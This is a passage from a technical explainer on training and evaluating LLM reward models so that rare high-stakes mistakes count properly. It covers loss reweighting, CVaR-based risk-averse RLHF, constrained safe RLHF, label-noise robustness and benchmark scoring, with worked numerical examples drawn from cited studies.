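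*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to weights that change during training, which covers many methods that target the worst cases. ("ERM" means ordinary training on the average loss.) The simplest proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each update to the parameters is a combination of the training inputs, and only one set of parameters reachable through such updates fits all the examples. Training therefore ends at the same parameters whatever the example weights, although the weights affect the path it takes. Very wide neural networks behave almost the same way, and adding a penalty on the parameters lets the example weights affect the outcome only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. These proofs assume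 unlimited training, and real networks are neither linear nor extremely wide.

### Stopping early

In practice, training often ends long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton noted that developers usually fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes through the data, while the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what weights do early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions together, by about step 70.

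In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. With suitable weights, it takes at most 1.41 times as long, whatever R is. Training ends at the same point with or without weights. For R = 10,000, roughly the imbalance in the earlier example of 100,000 comparisons, the last distinction would take 100 times as long without weights, so a run that stopped early could miss it completely. The model uses squared error and describes only the training data, so it gives a reason to expect a benefit from weighting but doesn't estimate its size.

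Even with early stopping, the evidence does not show that weighting the loss works better than adjusting the model after training. In the pneumonia experiment, the adjusted model had the lower weighted loss after every pass through the data, and both methods did best within the first ten passes. Zhai and colleagues report that on benchmarks drawn from real applications, reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping. Developers also have to decide when to stop, and a validation set made up almost entirely of ordinary cases gives them little information about performance on the rare ones.

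### Tests on reward models

The closest test on a reward model is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which weights comparisons by how strongly judges preferred the winner. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons with three losses: the plain log loss, one with a margin of 1 to 3, and one that multiplied each term by 1 to 3. They tried each loss on two starting models, a general language model and one they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

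| Loss | Overall, general start | Safety, general start | Overall, helpfulness start | Safety, helpfulness start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 91.5% | 90.5% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 94.3% |

When training started from the general model, weighting raised safety accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered reasoning accuracy by 1.9. When it started from the helpfulness model, weighting raised safety accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be noise. Without weighting, starting from the helpfulness model instead of the general one raised safety accuracy by 3.2 points, more than weighting did in either case. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still used the same loss for its reward models seven months later. But the weights reflect how strong a preference is, not how costly a mistake would be, and their ratio of 3 to 1 is far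 below the ratios that make rare errors dominate.

Larger changes to the weights on training comparisons can clearly change a large reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to stop a 9-billion-parameter reward model from favouring long, heavily formatted answers. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and checked which training comparisons' losses rose and fell with the loss on a benchmark. Giving more weight to those comparisons should lower the benchmark loss. They used these correlations to calculate a weight for every comparison, then retrained the model.

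Weighting raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard cases, where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and lowered it from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy cases, where the better answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights therefore shifted accuracy from easy cases to hard ones in a large network, as we would expect from the argument for weighting.

The weights also caused accuracy to collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, and the researchers traced most of the drop to a small class of training comparisons. The same method could target costly errors if someone had a good benchmark of high-stakes comparisons, but this experiment targeted style and measured success on the same benchmark used to set the weights.

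### Adjusting afterwards or collecting more data

For a reward model, adjusting after training means subtracting a penalty from the learned reward of a dangerous response. This works for costs that depend on which response wins, like those in the X-ray experiments. It can't replace a weight on a whole prompt, such as one about an overdose, because such a weight doesn't change the ideal reward gap and only makes it more important to estimate that gap accurately. The results of Autor and colleagues therefore don't count against weighting high-stakes prompts.

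Adjustment also relies on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the earlier drug-dose example, 60% of judges preferred the reckless answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4. A penalty of 2.2, the natural log of the 9-to-1 weight, therefore puts the cautious answer ahead. But if the reward model has learned mostly from ordinary prompts and predicts 95%, the gap is 2.9, and the reckless answer still scores higher after the penalty.

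Checking calibration requires data on the scarce cases. Estimating a frequency of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes around 1,500 labelled cases. If one comparison in 10,000 is high-stakes, getting that many from a random sample would take 15 million comparisons. But weighted training is also limited by this scarcity, so the scarcity is no reason to prefer it. On pneumonia, adjusting after training worked better than weighted training with only about 190 positive training images.

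Collecting more high-stakes comparisons addresses their scarcity directly. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, ten of them high-stakes, either giving those ten a weight of 100 or collecting 1,000 more would raise the high-stakes share of the loss to about 1%. But if judges are evenly split on some question, an estimate of that split from ten judgements has a standard error of 16 percentage points, whatever their weight. With 1,010 judgements, it would be 1.6 points.

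When Byrd and Lipton removed some training images of one of two animals, their networks labelled more test images as the other animal, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Because weighting can fail in this way, Zhai and colleagues recommend more data or a better starting point. Jiang and colleagues' safety reward model got better at ordering responses by severity mainly because of the added severity data, although the main test used pairs made by the same procedure as the training data.

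Developers who collect such data should choose comparisons by prompt, not by which answer won, because selecting on the winner shifts the learned rewards just as weighting by outcome does. They also need judges who can recognise the costly mistake. If judges without medical knowledge prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose, collecting more of their comparisons will only make the reward model fit that error more closely.

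## What changes when training targets the worst cases instead of the average?

Worst-case training puts the weight on whichever comparisons currently have the highest loss, or on whichever of the policy's answers currently score lowest. Both versions use a risk measure from finance. Unlike weighting comparisons by their stakes, neither requires someone to decide in advance which comparisons have high stakes.

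### The mean of the worst outcomes

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both describe the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, when higher scores are better. VaR is the score at the edge of that fraction, or formally the lowest score z for which the chance of scoring z or less is at least α. CVaR is the mean score within that fraction. The table compares two policies.

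| | Erratic policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1 in 99% of cases, −100 in 1% | 0 in 95% of cases, −1 in 5% |
| Mean | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | −1 |
| CVaR at 5% | −19.2 | −1 |

The worst 5% of the erratic policy's outcomes consists of the 1% that score −100 and another 4% that score 1, so its CVaR is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −19.2. The erratic policy has the higher mean and VaR, but the steady policy has the higher CVaR. VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so the erratic policy's VaR would still be 1 if the −100 became −1,000,000.

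Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that makes CVaR practical to optimise. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give it in the form that suits rewards:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[max(η − Z, 0)] }.

Here Z is the score and η is a trial threshold. The second term penalises outcomes that fall short of η, and the formula reaches its maximum when η equals the VaR. For the erratic policy, η = 1 gives a shortfall of 101 in 1% of cases, or 1.01 on average. Dividing by 0.05 gives 20.2, and 1 − 20.2 is again −19.2. Because the formula uses an ordinary average instead of sorting outcomes, gradient methods can adjust η and the policy together.

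CVaR is still not very sensitive to disasters much rarer than α. Suppose a policy scores 1 except for a one-in-a-million loss of 10,000. Its CVaR at 5% is about 0.8, compared with 1 without the disaster, because ordinary outcomes outnumber the disaster by about 50,000 to one even within the worst 5%. The CVaR would be about −99 at an α of 0.01% and −10,000 at an α of one in a million. So developers need a rough idea of how rare the disaster is before they can choose an α small enough to reflect it.

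### Protecting every large group of comparisons

CVaR can apply to a reward model's loss on comparisons or to the rewards of a policy's answers. With a loss, high values are bad, so CVaR is the mean of the highest fraction α, and the formula becomes a minimum:

CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(L − η, 0)] }.

This version gives a guarantee about changes in the data. Give each comparison a weight q of at least 0 and at most 1/α, with the weights averaging 1. Then for any η,

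E[qL] = η + E[q(L − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) × E[max(L − η, 0)].

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and gives every remaining term the largest permitted weight. Minimizing the right-hand side over η gives the CVaR, so no permitted reweighting has an average loss above it. Putting weight 1/α on the worst fraction α of cases and 0 on the rest gives an average loss equal to the CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the same equivalence for rewards.

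If a reward model has a CVaR of 0.3 at an α of 5%, its average loss is at most 0.3 on every group that makes up at least 5% of the data. The same limit holds after any shift that makes no comparison more than 20 times as common, so 1/α acts like the cap on the density ratio in the earlier regret bound. Neither guarantee requires anyone to identify the groups or predict the shift in advance.

The guarantee is weak for smaller groups. In the earlier example, high-stakes comparisons made up 0.01% of the data, and their average loss could be as high as 500 × 0.3 = 150. Lowering α to 0.01% would bring the limit back to the CVaR itself, but in a dataset of 100,000 the objective would then depend at any given time on only the ten comparisons with the highest loss, which may not be the ten with the highest stakes. Developers could apply CVaR to a cost-weighted loss, but that would again require the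 costs.

Worst-case training may also have little effect on a large network, because the earlier proofs that example weights lose their effect as training continues also apply to many methods that target the worst cases.

### Training a policy on its own worst answers

Applied to a policy's rewards, CVaR measures the low-outcome tail, the worst few per cent of outcomes that the policy produces. Chaudhary and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as risk-averse RLHF. Let G be the learned reward of an answer minus its contribution to the KL penalty. Ordinary training maximises the average of G, while risk-averse RLHF maximises

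average over prompts x of CVaR_α(G(x, Y)),

where Y is an answer that the policy writes to x. To estimate this, training ranks the sampled answers by reward and updates the policy on the lowest ones. At α = 1 the "worst fraction" is every answer, and the method reduces to ordinary RLHF.

This objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it does not single out the worst prompts. Suppose every answer to an overdose question scores −100, every other answer scores 1, and one prompt in 10,000 is about an overdose. The objective falls only from 1 to 0.99, whatever share α of the answers counts as worst. Pooling the answers to all prompts before selecting the worst would give 0.80 at an α of 5% and −100 at 0.01%. Risk-averse RLHF therefore helps when a policy occasionally gives a terrible answer to a question it usually answers well, but it helps much less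 when the policy always fails on a rare kind of question.

Each risk-averse policy also has a fixed α. Liu and colleagues trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so an operator could ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. They maximise the same objective, averaged over a range of α values. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α, which lets them use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead of ranking answers. An addition to the policy, about 1% of its parameters, adjusts its behaviour according to α.

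Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. The table gives the average score of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers on two tasks. A cost model scores harmlessness in the first task, and a classifier scores how positive a film review is in the second. Higher is better in both.

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
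|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse, at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single policy with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single policy nearly matches policies trained separately for each test. On the film reviews, training at α = 0.9, which is close to ordinary training, raised the score of the worst 80% but left the worst 20% lower than with no training, so the tail needs its own measure. This result is only suggestive, because trained policies' scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between runs. On harmlessness, the most cautious training did better on both measures.

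Liu and colleagues graded the answers with the same kind of learned scores that they trained on. They also used a separate language model as a judge, and its results largely supported the ranking of methods. But those results were win rates, which don't measure how bad the worst answers are.

Risk-averse training depends more heavily on the reward model, because the learned reward determines which cases count as the worst. If the reward model overrates an answer containing a lethal dose, that answer is treated as a good outcome, and training on a smaller fraction α of the worst cases does not correct this. Errors in the high-reward tail therefore remain as dangerous as under average training.

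There is also no accepted way to choose α. Liu and colleagues found that other fields usually set it by regulation or by trying several values. Work on energy systems often uses 1% to 10%. The smallest value Liu and colleagues used in training was 10%, which is a thousand times the share of high-stakes comparisons in the earlier example.

### Finding bad answers to train on

Small values of α also waste samples, because at an α of 0.1% only about one answer in a thousand falls in the tail. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that as training makes bad answers rarer, the policy gets fewer chances to learn from them.

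Their remedy, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write bad answers. Its target gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π(y) × exp(−c × r(y)),

which is the exponential formula from the earlier sections with the sign reversed. A larger c favours lower rewards, while the factor π(y) keeps the second model on answers that the policy might still write. Each training step combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers with a direct reduction in the policy's log-probability of the bad ones.

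Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a single prompt with two-token answers, where they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly and then almost stopped. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

RePULSe was then compared with ordinary methods by training models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. Every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very bad answers, at least where that frequency was already low. The advantage depended on training the policy nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where convergence takes longer, the ordinary methods did better because they made more updates.

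In the larger experiments, "very bad" meant a reward below a fixed threshold, so RePULSe neither looked for nor counted harmful answers that the reward model scores highly. RePULSe also trains a model specifically to write harmful text, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could do damage if someone released or stole it.

### Limiting harm with a constraint

Developers can also keep the average reward as the goal and add a limit on harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, judges choose which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. A reward model is fitted to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmfulness judgements. Training then maximises the policy's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero.

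Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test in two steps. The first trains a candidate policy under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below a chosen limit. The second runs the candidate on m prompts kept out of training and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost,

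mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted failure rate δ. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and developers can fall back on the original model. Under the test's assumptions, the chance of returning a policy whose average cost is over the limit is at most δ.

In 30 runs with a δ of 10%, the new algorithm never returned an unsafe policy. At five limits, it was compared with Safe RLHF. Both met the three most lenient limits, but only the new algorithm met the two strictest. Each of these results came from a single run. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 test prompts for harmlessness, the new algorithm won 46 comparisons and lost 29.

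The constraint limits the average cost assigned by a learned cost model, so safe answers can offset dangerous ones. A policy with a cost of −1 on 99.9% of answers and 900 on the rest has an average cost of about −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Constraining the CVaR of the cost, which is the average over the worst fraction α of answers, would remove most of this offsetting when the fraction of answers that fail is close to α.

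The test can also miss rare failures. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000 and every other answer has a cost of −1, so the true average is 9. A test on 4,000 prompts, the number in one of Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, has a 67% chance of containing no failure. The measured mean would then be −1 with no variation, and the policy would pass, even though δ is 10%. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is not true here. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded costs, and it is valid in this case. But because the range of costs is so wide, even a policy that never failed would need about 11.5 billion test prompts to pass.

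The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

### Hard cases and wrong labels

Worst-case training on comparisons depends heavily on correct labels. Suppose judges mislabel 5% of pairs, and a reward model correctly scores the better response 3 points higher in every pair. Its loss is 0.05 on each correct label and 3.05 on each wrong one. At an α of 5%, the worst comparisons are exactly the mislabelled ones, so the CVaR is 3.05. A reward model that scores all responses equally has a CVaR of only 0.69. Training on the CVaR would favour this useless model, although its average loss is more than three times as high.

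Let ε be the share of wrong labels, and suppose the reward model gives the better response the same lead in every pair. If ε is below α/2, minimising the CVaR gives the better response a predicted 1 − ε/α chance of winning. With 1% wrong labels and an α of 5%, that chance is 80%, whereas the ordinary log loss would give the correct 99%. Once ε reaches α/2, the best prediction is 50%, and the reward model learns nothing. Genuine disagreement between judges has the same effect as error, so a small α is especially risky with preference data.

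Training a policy on CVaR also amplifies the effect of wrong labels, because errors about tail outcomes can carry a weight of up to 1/α. Ni and Lai studied a learner that compares one new outcome with a fixed reference in each of K rounds, while an adversary reverses up to C of the labels. Their upper bound on total regret includes a term for ordinary sampling error that grows with √(K/α) and a term for reversed labels that grows with C/α. Lowering α from 1 (all outcomes) to 0.05 (the worst 5%) multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

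Ni and Lai limit the effect of wrong labels by giving less weight to comparisons unlike those the learner has already seen, where one wrong label could move the estimate most. In simulations with 20 reversed labels over 6,000 rounds, this roughly halved regret compared with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. But a rare high-stakes comparison is also likely to be unlike the others, so it would also lose weight.

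Other noise-robust methods also do the opposite of worst-case training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derived token weights that minimise an upper bound on the bias that wrong labels add to training. The weight on a token is proportional to

exp(−λ × (chance that the label is wrong) × (size of the token's gradient)),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The tokens that would change the policy most therefore count least, unless the label is certain to be right. The chance of an error is unknown, so in practice Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight where the policy finds the rejected token unusually likely compared with the chosen one. A policy that has learned to write the wrong dose would show the same pattern when the judge's label is correct.

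*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1. The label counts fully at w = 1, has no effect at ½ and is reversed at 0. Every comparison starts at w = 1, and w falls only when the policy clearly contradicts the label.

This works well on average. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons, some with labels reversed at random, and compared the result with ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, their method won 55% of the time and ordinary DPO won 35%. Yet at least half of the comparisons it marked as suspicious had not been reversed. It caught about 30% of the reversed labels and wrongly marked 11–13% of the others.

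Some of this confusion is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues proved that if a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, even someone who knew the true rewards would misclassify it with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the size of the true reward gap. When the gap is 2, that probability is 12%. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of n comparisons requires gaps of about log n. For 100,000 comparisons that is 11.5, a gap so large that judges would be almost unanimous.

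Now suppose that a reward model orders all the ordinary pairs in the earlier example correctly but gets the ten high-stakes pairs wrong, and that 5% of the ordinary labels are wrong. About 5,010 comparisons then have a high loss, 5,000 because the label is wrong and ten because the model is. At an α of 5%, worst-case training would give all of them up to 20 times their usual weight, while a noise-robust method would reduce their weight. The noise-robust method is better for average accuracy, since it reduces the weight of 500 wrong labels for every useful one. But the ten high-stakes pairs account for nearly all the potential harm, and the loss alone can't distinguish them from the mislabeled pairs.

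Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose a partial compromise in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They object that ordinary worst-case methods can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, so their method considers the worst case only for labels. If a share q of judges prefers the first response, training allows for any true share within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the degree of caution. When ρ is 0.1, the allowance is 16 percentage points if judges are evenly split and 3 points if 99% of them agree. This penalizes confident predictions where judges disagree.

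This protects a nearly unanimous judgement about a drug dose, even when the policy gives that judgement a low probability. It needs several judgements per pair, or a probability from a model, because with a single label q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. The caution can also hurt performance when labels are clean. On a public-health task with clean labels, Kim and colleagues' method won 35% of comparisons against the training examples, and ordinary DPO won 55%. When they reversed each preference with a probability of 30%, their method won 64% and ordinary DPO won 45%.

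Collecting new judgements would help more than a better formula. If independent judges err 5% of the time, and developers keep only the surprising labels that three new judges confirm, they would keep about nine of the ten high-stakes labels and about one of the 5,000 wrong ones. This would take about 5,300 new judgements if developers discard each label at the first disagreement. The new judges should not see the original choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested annotators for choice blindness, the tendency to accept as one's own a choice one did not make, and found that they failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

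### Attitudes to risk in the preferences themselves

People who compare risky options may already give rare disasters extra weight. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when a preference learner ignores this. A robot moved among pedestrians, and each of its possible actions had 50 simulated outcomes, a few of which might include a collision. Artificial users compared the actions. Some weighed outcomes by their true probabilities, the usual expected-utility assumption. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people overweight rare events and feel losses more than gains.

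Standard published estimates for prospect theory give a 1% chance of a loss the weight of about a 5.7% chance, and weight losses 2.25 times as much as gains. Leaving aside the theory's other adjustments, a person who fits these estimates avoids a 1% risk of collision as if a collision were about 13 times as bad as it really is to them. At a 50% risk, the factor is only about 2. A reward model based on expected utility has to fit both choices with a single collision penalty, so part of the person's attitude to risk is wrongly counted as how bad they consider a collision.

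Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed users follow expected utility and another that estimated users' risk attitudes along with their values. When users followed prospect theory, the second learner chose actions with much lower regret, and the first learner's regret stayed higher even with more data. When users followed expected utility, the first learner did better because the second had to estimate extra parameters for no benefit. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested this with real people.

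If a learned reward already reflects people's extra caution, training a policy on its CVaR counts that caution twice. Even counting it once may be a mistake, depending on what people would endorse. Someone who overestimates a 1% risk might want a robot to correct the error, while someone who knows the risk and still wants to avoid it might not. Comparisons of finished texts make it harder to tell misjudged risk from deliberate caution, because judges see one piece of medical advice, for example, and have to imagine how often it would go wrong.

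## How should a reward model be scored when mistakes differ in consequence?

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that most reward model benchmarks still rely on ranking accuracy, and that researchers do not understand well how this accuracy relates to the quality of the trained policy. Some newer scores predict that quality a little better, but they still do not account for how much harm a mistake would do.

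### What a benchmark score counts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one good response and three bad ones. A reward model gets such a prompt right if it scores the good response highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

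That average implicitly weights each mistake. The benchmark has 450 safety prompts but only 160 on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u. One mistake lowers the final score by 0.037 points on a safety prompt and by 0.104 points on an instruction prompt. Preferring an answer with a forbidden letter therefore lowers the score 2.8 times as much as a safety mistake, and every safety mistake lowers it by the same amount, however serious it is.

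The weight given to each mistake affects how reward models rank. LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.1 overall and 91.3 on safety, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 75.3 overall and 96.9 on safety. LMUnit ranks well above the Skywork model, although it made about 39 safety mistakes and the Skywork model made about 14. Whether those mistakes outweigh LMUnit's better results elsewhere depends on how serious they were, which the benchmark does not record.

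### What accuracy predicts

Accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of the answers it picked was 0.87. None of the seven tests measures safety, so this correlation provides little evidence about high-stakes answers.

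Accuracy is a poorer guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some higher-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

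*R-Align* (2026) describes an even sharper contrast between two reward models with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The learned reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations for three benchmarks of personal preferences, ranging from 0.09 to 0.26 with best-of-N results and from 0.03 to 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. These values are all consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, so they are weak evidence.

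### How far apart the rewards are

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the responses a policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. If almost all the responses get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

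They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train with. One that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast, provided that it scores one good response far above everything else.

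Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, using a separate reward model in place of human judgement to supply the true rewards. Five of the six were ordinary. The team made the sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had low variance. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

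The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more in long training runs, where the gains from an inaccurate reward model run out sooner, and in best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

In further experiments, different reward models worked best for different policies, so no single leaderboard can suit every developer.

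Average variance, like average error, can hide failures on the rare prompts where mistakes matter most. A reward model could give widely different rewards to drafts of an email but nearly the same reward to an answer recommending a safe dose and one recommending a lethal dose. Its average variance would be high, but training with it would do little to favour the safe dose.

### Harm to training and harm to people

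Shang and colleagues used their classification of reward errors to build a score called harm-aware accuracy. For a test prompt x, let y⁺ be the preferred response, let y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and so on be the others, and let V(x) be the average learned reward of the policy's own responses. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of test prompts for which

max over k of r(x, y_k⁻) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V(x) }.

Ordinary accuracy has only r(x, y⁺) on the right-hand side. With the extra term, a wrong ranking does not count as an error when all the worse responses score below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses rarer anyway.

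Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

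In harm-aware accuracy, "harm" means harm to optimisation. Suppose the policy's answers to an overdose question get an average reward of 2, and the reward model gives a lethal dose 1.5 and a safe dose 1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not. That makes sense for training, which would tend to make both answers less likely because both score below average. But if developers used the same reward model to choose between the two answers, they would get the lethal one. And when harm-aware accuracy does count a mistake, it gives no extra weight to one that favours a lethal dose over one that favours a clumsy greeting.

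The word "severity" can mislead in the same way. Afsharrad and colleagues use it for how far a worse response outscores a better one. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how much a reward model's confidence in the preferred response falls after changes to the text, such as added typing errors. Its severity score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. If confidence falls by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, the score is 2, which is a very large effect. If confidence drops from 99% to 1% on one pair in 1,000 and stays the same on the others, the score is only 0.03. The method is good at detecting small, widespread weaknesses, but a rare collapse in confidence would barely raise the score.

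### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Even a reward model that perfectly predicted judges' choices would be only as safe as those choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. The table shows six of the twelve language models with reported results, all now superseded. The preference score is the model's strength in a Bradley–Terry ranking.

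| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Preference and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated across the twelve models in the study's table. The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, but the next two had some of the lowest. A figure in the study shows a correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of −0.64, whereas the table's data give −0.06 for both. The table omits a thirteenth model that the study covered, but including it could not bring the rank correlation below about −0.26.

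Even this comparison is unreliable, because the models were given different tasks. Models that can read images got more of the difficult image-based cases. Among answers about electrocardiograms, 90% had a failure in accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% of those about endocrinology. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on what clinicians asked it.

Stronger evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless in 4.0% of cases, and the one they had rated less accurate in 2.1%. For each criterion, 39% to 46% of votes went to an answer rated no higher than its rival, a result Elhassan and colleagues emphasize more. But most of those were ties, and it is reasonable to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no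 advantage on any safety criterion.

Votes rarely contradict ratings directly, but the contradiction rates do not measure how serious those contradictions are. On harmlessness, about 206 votes (4.0%) contradicted the ratings. The study counts a vote for an answer rated +1 over one rated +2 the same as a vote for an answer rated −2 over one rated +2, although the first may endanger nobody and the second could be disastrous.

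Elhassan and colleagues also produced an adjusted ranking by reversing the vote whenever a clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. Several of the more cautious models moved up. But the rule would reverse at most about 6% of the fully rated comparisons, and a reversed vote counts the same whether the ratings differed by one point or four. The adjusted ranking therefore uses safety ratings but does not weight them by consequence.

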